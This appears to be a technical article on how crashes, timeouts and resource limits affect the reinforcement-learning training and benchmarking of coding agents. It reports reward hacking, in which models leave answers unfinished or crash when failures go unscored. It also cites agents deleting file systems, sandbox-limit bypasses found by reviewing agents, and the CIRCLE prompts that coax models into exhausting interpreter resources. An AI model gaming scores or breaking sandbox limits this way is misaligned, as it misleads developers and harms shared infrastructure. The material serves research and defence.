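Repeating attempts that the agent itself crashed inflates its measured success rate. Suppose an agent exhausts its memory in 20 percent of attempts and solves the task in half of the others. Its true success rate is 40 percent. If the program drops the crashed attempts, or repeats each one until it finishes, the measured rate rises to 50 percent on average because the crashes no longer affect the score.

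### Timed-out rollouts

Timeouts are harder to classify because the agent may have wasted time, the task may need more time, or the server may have been slow. Two projects that trained software-repair agents reached opposite conclusions about whether to exclude timed-out rollouts from the update.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes compact filtering, which masks every rollout that reaches the 20-minute time limit, the maximum number of steps or the maximum text length. A masked rollout has no direct effect on the update, even if the agent's patch would have passed the tests. The developers argue that an agent can stumble on a correct patch without recognising it and then continue changing unrelated files. Rewarding the whole rollout would reinforce those later edits as well. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

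*SWE-Master* (2026) tested this approach on its own model. The reward fell continuously, and training eventually collapsed. It instead submits whatever patch exists when the agent runs out of time, steps or text. The rollout earns 0.5 instead of 1 if the patch passes, and 0 if it fails. It still masks rollouts in which the container failed to start or the server returned an error.

They attribute the disagreement to the starting models and the tasks. Their model had first learned from many examples of long, successful repairs, whereas Together AI used reinforcement learning alone, on simpler tasks. This is plausible, but their experiment compared masking with a method that also gave half credit to unfinished work, so the half credit may explain part of the difference. A third run that scored every timeout 0 would help separate the two effects.

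Half credit matters most on hard tasks. If one of four rollouts has a correct patch at the time limit and the other three fail, it gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a full success would. If two others finish correctly and one fails, the timed-out rollout gets −0.30. Training then favours the rollouts that finished in time, but still treats a late solution as much better than a wrong one.

Neither result settles how to treat a command that exhausts memory, because both experiments combined different kinds of timeouts and limits, and masking doesn't distinguish between causes. A slow server can push good rollouts past the deadline, which is a reason to mask them. But if the agent keeps starting endless loops, masking leaves that behaviour unpenalised.

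### When crashing costs nothing

If the program quarantines crashes that the agent caused, an agent that is about to fail does better by crashing. Let q be the chance that the current attempt will succeed, p the share of successes in its group and σ the group's standard deviation. The expected advantage of finishing is about

(q − p)/σ.

A quarantined crash has no advantage, positive or negative, so crashing scores better than finishing whenever the attempt's chance of success, q, is below the group's success rate, p. For example, if half of the group succeeds and this attempt has a 30 percent chance, finishing has an expected advantage of −0.4.

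Training doesn't directly reinforce the crash, because a quarantined rollout contributes nothing to the update. But training does lower the probability of rollouts that finish and fail, and some of that probability can shift to crashing, even if the agent doesn't plan it.

The closest measurement is of overlong answers, not memory use or crashes. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning tasks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. It compares three ways of treating answers that the limit cut off.

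| Treatment of cut-off answers | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Scored 0 | Fewer answers reached the limit, and overall accuracy rose |
| Left out before the averages | More answers reached the limit, and overall accuracy fell |
| Left out after the averages | Results were between the other two |

When the program left cut-off answers out before computing the averages, the finished answers became more accurate, but a growing share never finished. The researchers describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing what the developers want. They explain it by splitting overall accuracy into two factors:

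overall accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers.

Leaving unfinished answers out of the score removes the incentive to finish more of them. The same would apply to an agent that crashes. If it finishes 60 percent of its rollouts and solves half of those, it solves 30 percent overall. If it later finishes only 40 percent but solves 60 percent of those, its measured accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent while its true success rate falls to 24 percent.

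Removing a rollout before computing the averages is right when the server killed it, but in this experiment doing so gave the worst result when the model's own behaviour caused the missing score. The experiment doesn't show that agents will learn to exhaust memory. A model can exceed a length limit just by continuing to write, while exhausting memory usually takes a particular kind of command, so models may learn to avoid a score that way less often.

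The researchers also tested the models later with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which most answers didn't reach, and all three treatments gave the same accuracy. Scoring cut-off answers 0 had shortened the model's answers without reducing its ability to solve problems when it had more room. This is some evidence that an ordinary failure score doesn't have to permanently discourage longer work.

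### Penalties below zero

A score of 0 removes the incentive to crash on purpose, but it makes a crash no worse than a wrong answer, so some developers add a penalty. For software-repair tasks, Pu and colleagues gave −0.2 to rollouts that crashed, timed out, produced no patch or produced one that couldn't be applied. A patch that failed its tests still scored 0. They wanted to distinguish attempts that left nothing to test from those that produced a wrong patch.

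The paper describes the rule for assigning blame in connection with the app server, but doesn't explain how server crashes were separated from agent crashes on the software tasks. Giving server crashes −0.2 as well would do more harm than wrongly scoring them 0. The trained model improved from 31.3 to 47.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but no version was trained without the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

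DeepSeek also treats a crash as worse than an ordinary failure. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents have deleted critical programs and whole file systems. If an agent crashes its environment, the platform records a failed rollout and sends a "repercussion" signal to the training program. The report doesn't give the signal's size, explain how it changes the update or measure its effect.

The size of a penalty can be misleading because the program divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows a group with four successes, three wrong patches and one crash.

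| Reward for the crash | Each success | Each wrong patch | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.2 | +0.99 | −0.90 | −1.28 |
| −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| −15 | +0.46 | +0.27 | −2.64 |

A penalty of −0.2 has a modest effect here. A penalty of −15 lowers the group's average so much that even wrong patches get a positive advantage, and the difference in advantage between a right and a wrong patch shrinks from 2 to about 0.2.

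A small penalty can also have a large effect if no rollout succeeds. In a group of seven wrong patches and one crash, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the crash −2.65 and each wrong patch +0.38, whether the penalty is −0.2 or −15. Training then discourages the crash but also slightly reinforces the seven wrong patches, whereas without a penalty the group would have no effect on the model. Subtracting only the average would keep the effect proportional to the penalty.

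Harsh penalties can also make an agent too cautious, as older experiments with much simpler agents show. *Autotuning PID control using Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that chose control settings for a simulated robot. In early tests, a penalty of −15 for a crash made the agent prefer settings it rated as safe and explore fewer of the better ones. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which studied unwanted side effects in a game world, agents with larger penalties tended to do nothing and never completed their goals. When the world also changed at random, penalties for changes the agent hadn't caused drowned out the rewards for success. Penalising agents for server crashes could have a similar effect.

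A coding agent might become too cautious by avoiding large test suites. Suppose running the full suite raises the chance of a correct patch from 50 to 60 percent, but one run in ten exceeds the memory limit and ends the rollout. The expected reward with the full suite is

0.9 · 0.6 − 0.1 · c = 0.54 − 0.1c,

where c is the size of the penalty. Without the suite, it is 0.5. With no penalty or one of 0.2, running the suite is still worthwhile. Above 0.4, the agent does better by skipping it, even though testing produces more correct patches.

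The published results on coding agents don't measure this effect. To test for it, researchers could train otherwise identical agents, each with a different penalty, and compare how often they run full test suites and large builds. They would also need to count crashes and solved tasks, because an agent that runs fewer heavy commands may have learned to work efficiently or may have stopped checking its work.

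## Choosing limits and testing them

The limits an operator sets affect how often an agent risks a crash by running a full test suite. Tight limits protect neighbouring sandboxes and cut costs, but they also kill some valid solutions and favour strategies that use few resources. Raising the limits lets those solutions finish but also lets agents succeed by brute force.

The Terminal-Bench statistics task `bn-fit-modify` shows the effect of tight limits. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. In a small sandbox, the installation uses up the memory before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which works in the same sandbox.

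The opposite problem appeared when Terminal-Bench (2026) set no limits on processor, memory, storage or time for a set of tasks. Agents readily ran full test suites, some of which took well over 20 minutes, when a few targeted tests would have covered their latest change.

More hardware can also make new solutions possible. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on simulated robots. In a soccer task, agents that had a GPU and a training library used them to train a controller, and only trained controllers won. Some evaluations test whether agents use resources sparingly. For example, *AgentSLABench* (2026) specifies processor, memory, time and network budgets for each task and rewards success within them.

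### Anthropic's experiment with six settings

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a Kubernetes cluster and got scores that didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of sandbox errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster used the benchmark's recommended processor capacity and memory for each task as both the request and the limit, so a container could be killed for briefly exceeding them. The leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which lets containers briefly exceed the recommended amounts.

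To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell each time the limit was loosened.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8 percent | – |
| 3x | 2.1 percent | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
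| No cap | 0.5 percent | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting made no difference.

Between 3x and no cap, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run that avoided an error had gone on to succeed, those runs would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Anthropic concludes that extra resources beyond about 3x let agents solve tasks in ways that had not worked under tighter limits, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

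Anthropic says that below 3x, most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. The scores alone don't establish this, because errors fell by 3.7 points and the success rate rose by about 2, as would happen if roughly half of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded. The rise was also small enough to be noise, so Anthropic's observation that the crashed runs were not heading towards correct solutions is better evidence.

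Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in its other models but varied in size. It also ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, ten times each, with up to five times the baseline memory. Scores rose steadily with memory, but only by 1.54 points in total. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources.

### How Terminal-Bench revised its limits

In the original benchmark, task contributors set the limits based on their own resource use. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had limits too low for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

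Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe the repairs in version 2.1. Where a limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. They chose not to tune every limit through repeated trials because that would have required many runs and added another subjective choice. A limit set by their rule may still be too low if an agent finds a valid solution that needs far more memory than the reference.

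Reducing the number of cores a task can see is sometimes a better fix than raising its memory limit. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier revision in which the Chinese company Z.ai stopped one task's parallel builds from running out of memory this way.

Time limits also had a large effect. More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ended in a timeout. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. Much of the difference came from speed rather than which tasks the agent could solve.

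For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method. It ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose processor, memory and time settings that didn't affect the final scores. The time limit is now eight hours for every task. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a reviewer of the benchmark, explains that some tasks in version 3.0 had failed because the budget was too small for the work.

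Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and the strongest models rarely or never reach the time limit. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the maximum output length. The announcement gives no error rates. The same update also removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so the new limits may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Anthropic and Terminal-Bench also compare scores with different baselines. Anthropic recommends a ceiling at which scores are still indistinguishable from those under strict limits, which keeps some pressure on the agent to economise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 compares scores with those from runs that had ample resources, which removes most of that pressure. In Anthropic's experiment, a 3x ceiling meets Anthropic's criterion, but the score was almost 4 points lower than with no cap. Comparing with amply resourced runs is the better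 choice for an operator who wants to know what an agent can do.

### A procedure for choosing limits

These experiments suggest the following procedure for an operator who doesn't want the limits to affect success:

1. Check that the reference solution and the tests finish with a margin, such as the factor of 1.5 in Terminal-Bench 2.1.
2. Run the agents several times per task with ample room, on a host without other work. Record peak memory, process count, disk use, output and running time.
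3. Repeat the runs under several lower limits.
4. Choose the lowest limit at which the success rate stays within a margin fixed in advance.
5. Publish the limits and how the platform enforces them.
6. Repeat the procedure when the model or harness changes.

The recorded peaks in resource use show which limits are worth testing. Peaks from runaway commands should not count, because a command that allocates memory endlessly will fill whatever is available. Wang and colleagues set processor, memory and disk caps for each task based on its measured needs, and continue to monitor use during the runs.

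In the third step, the operator should mix runs under different limits in one queue. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, although it did not measure the effect formally. If all the runs with low limits ran at a busy time, the limits would look more harmful than they are. The operator also needs to do a final check at the platform's normal load, because Li and colleagues found that other jobs sharing the hardware can change scores too.

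Deciding whether a score has changed takes more runs than many evaluations use. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. The number of complete runs needed under each limit is approximately

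r = 2 · (2.8 · s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of a single run's score and d is the smallest change worth detecting. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting such a change at the usual 5 percent significance level. For s = 1.5 and d = 2 points, the operator needs nine runs per limit. A benchmark with only 89 tasks has noisier scores. With the same noise per task as in SWE-bench Verified's 500, it would need about 50.

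With too few runs, even a harmful limit can appear to make no difference. The average can also hide a task that the limit has made impossible, so the operator should check any task whose successful runs came close to the limit.

The published description of a limit has to say how it is enforced, because different mechanisms have different effects. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports a cap of about 5.7 GiB per process, set with `ulimit -v`. Under this cap, an oversized allocation fails with an error that the program may be able to handle, whereas exceeding a cgroup's memory limit can get the process killed. The cap applies to each process separately, so twelve processes could together exceed the machine's 64 GiB. The researchers describe it as a safety cap, not an estimate of what agents need.

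Terminal-Bench has told agents their time limit since version 3.0, which lets them decide whether a long build is worth starting.

Limits that suit one model may not suit another. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes timed out even with eight hours per task. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) set limits after the smallest model entered a loop in a preliminary run and filled the writable disk. Terminal-Bench now treats any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, which requires new runs.

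### What carries over to training

The kernel enforces memory limits the same way during training and evaluation, so measured peaks are useful for both, but a kill has different consequences in each. At Anthropic's 1x error rate, 38 percent of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one failed sandbox, compared with 16 percent at the 3x rate. These figures assume that failures are independent, but in practice they probably cluster in a few demanding tasks, which would affect fewer groups but damage those groups more.

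Anthropic counts the kills in its experiment as infrastructure errors. But Pu and colleagues treat a rollout that exceeds its own memory allowance as the agent's fault and score it 0. If the limit is too tight, this rule would discourage valid work. In `bn-fit-modify`, for example, the agent would become less likely to install the standard packages and more likely to write the mathematics by hand.

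This is an inference from how the advantage works. The Anthropic and Terminal-Bench tests used models that did not learn from the runs, so the results don't show how limits change the strategies a model learns. The factor of 3 may not carry over either, because it depends on Terminal-Bench's original recommendations. An agent's behaviour also changes during training, so an operator should measure both an early and a late version of the model.

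Limits are often tighter in training than in evaluation, to save compute. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens of context per training rollout, but 150 turns and twice the context in evaluation. Training requires several rollouts per task, while evaluation requires only one. The paper also cites evidence that shorter rollouts can make training more stable.

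Some training projects base time limits on the running time of a reference solution. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) allows three times the reference time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. A 5-second reference therefore gives a 15-second limit. If the reference takes 20 seconds, the maximum cuts the limit to 1.5 times the reference time. If it takes 40 seconds, an equally slow solution would always fail.

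Very short time limits can make the reward depend on the machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compared two environments for running programs. Their pass rates were close with a 10-second limit, but with a 0.1-second limit many more programs passed in the local environment because it measured shorter running times for the same code.

### Exhausting each resource on purpose

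A limit in a configuration file may not work as intended, so an operator should test it by trying to exceed it. The test needs a disposable sandbox on a host without valuable work, and a second sandbox on the same host that repeats a timed task during the test to show whether other sandboxes are affected.

| Resource | Test program | Result if the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fills memory past the limit | The kernel kills processes only in this sandbox |
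| Memory-backed files | Writes a large file to `/dev/shm` | The write fails, or any kill stays inside the sandbox |
| Processor | Runs more busy loops than the quota has cores | The loops slow down, but the neighbour does not |
| Processes | Keeps starting processes | New ones fail at the cap, and cleanup removes the rest |
| Disk space | Reserves and writes very large files | The file system refuses at the quota |
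| File entries | Creates empty files | Creation fails at the cap, but the neighbour can still create files |
| Output | Prints without end | Stored output stops growing at its cap |
| Time | Starts a child process that outlives the command | The timeout ends both |

After each test, the operator should destroy the sandbox and check that the host has recovered its memory and disk space.

Passing such tests does not prove that the limits are complete. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a sandbox runner for small coding agents. AI agents wrote the runner and its scripted attacks, and separate AI agents looked for weaknesses the scripts had missed. The first version passed all 52 scripted attacks, but the reviewing agents still reserved 10 GiB of the host's disk in 0.005 seconds. The second version passed all 60 scripted attacks after corrections to the tests,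 but a sandbox could still reserve 6 GiB in 0.012 seconds or create 200,000 files in 2.4 seconds.

Because Linux lets a program reserve disk space without writing data to it, an agent can fill a disk before a monitor that checks every ten seconds can stop it. At the measured rate of file creation, a sandbox would use up the 6.1 million file entries of a typical 100 GB disk in about 73 seconds.

The reviewers also found that the agent could create a sparse file, which has a large nominal size but takes up little space, and that the host then copied it in full outside the sandbox. Tests should therefore include the steps in which the host collects an agent's files. The final runner allows two processors, 10 GiB of memory and 4,096 processes, and its temporary file systems have caps on both bytes and file entries. It withstood all 200 scripted attacks, and the reviewers found no further weakness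 of high or medium severity. A job can still slow others through the model server they share.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier suite of 51 tests that covers a wider range of sandbox weaknesses. One test occupies the processor and other resources, and another fills the disk with random data. Most of the others check access to files, system information and outside networks. When the researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source framework for assessing AI models, they found that the existing protections largely worked, but they also found exposed environment variables that needed investigation.

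### CIRCLE and the code interpreters of 2025

In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested whether models would exhaust resources when a user asked them to. The benchmark covers code interpreters, the sandboxes in which model providers run code for their customers, and has 1,260 prompts aimed at processor time, memory and disk. Sixty of them request heavy use directly. The other 1,200 pair each of 60 other requests with 20 innocent-sounding introductions, such as a claim that the user is calibrating a test server.

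Chua sent the prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google, and the interpreters ran any code the models submitted. GPT-4.1 then classified the outcomes.

| Model | Refused | Asked a question or offered an alternative | Incorrect code | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 15.8% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
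| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

The models rarely refused, but the results are weak evidence of whether the providers' limits worked. Chua counts completed requests as unsafe, although the prompts were designed to stay within typical interpreter limits, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory. In one example, the model simply calculated the shape of the largest array that would fit comfortably within about 2 GiB. The benchmark did not measure effects on the providers' machines or on other customers.

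The timeouts are ambiguous too. Google documented a 30-second limit for its interpreter, while Chua found no documented limit for OpenAI's. One prompt asks for a calculation that lasts 90 to 150 seconds, which could not finish within Google's limit. The Gemini models' many timeouts may therefore show that the limit worked.

Chua also concludes that innocent-sounding prompts weaken the models' defences. However, the direct and indirect prompts request different calculations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of phrasing. A later review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), notes that Chua reports no measure of agreement between raters, so the reliability of GPT-4.1's classifications is unknown.
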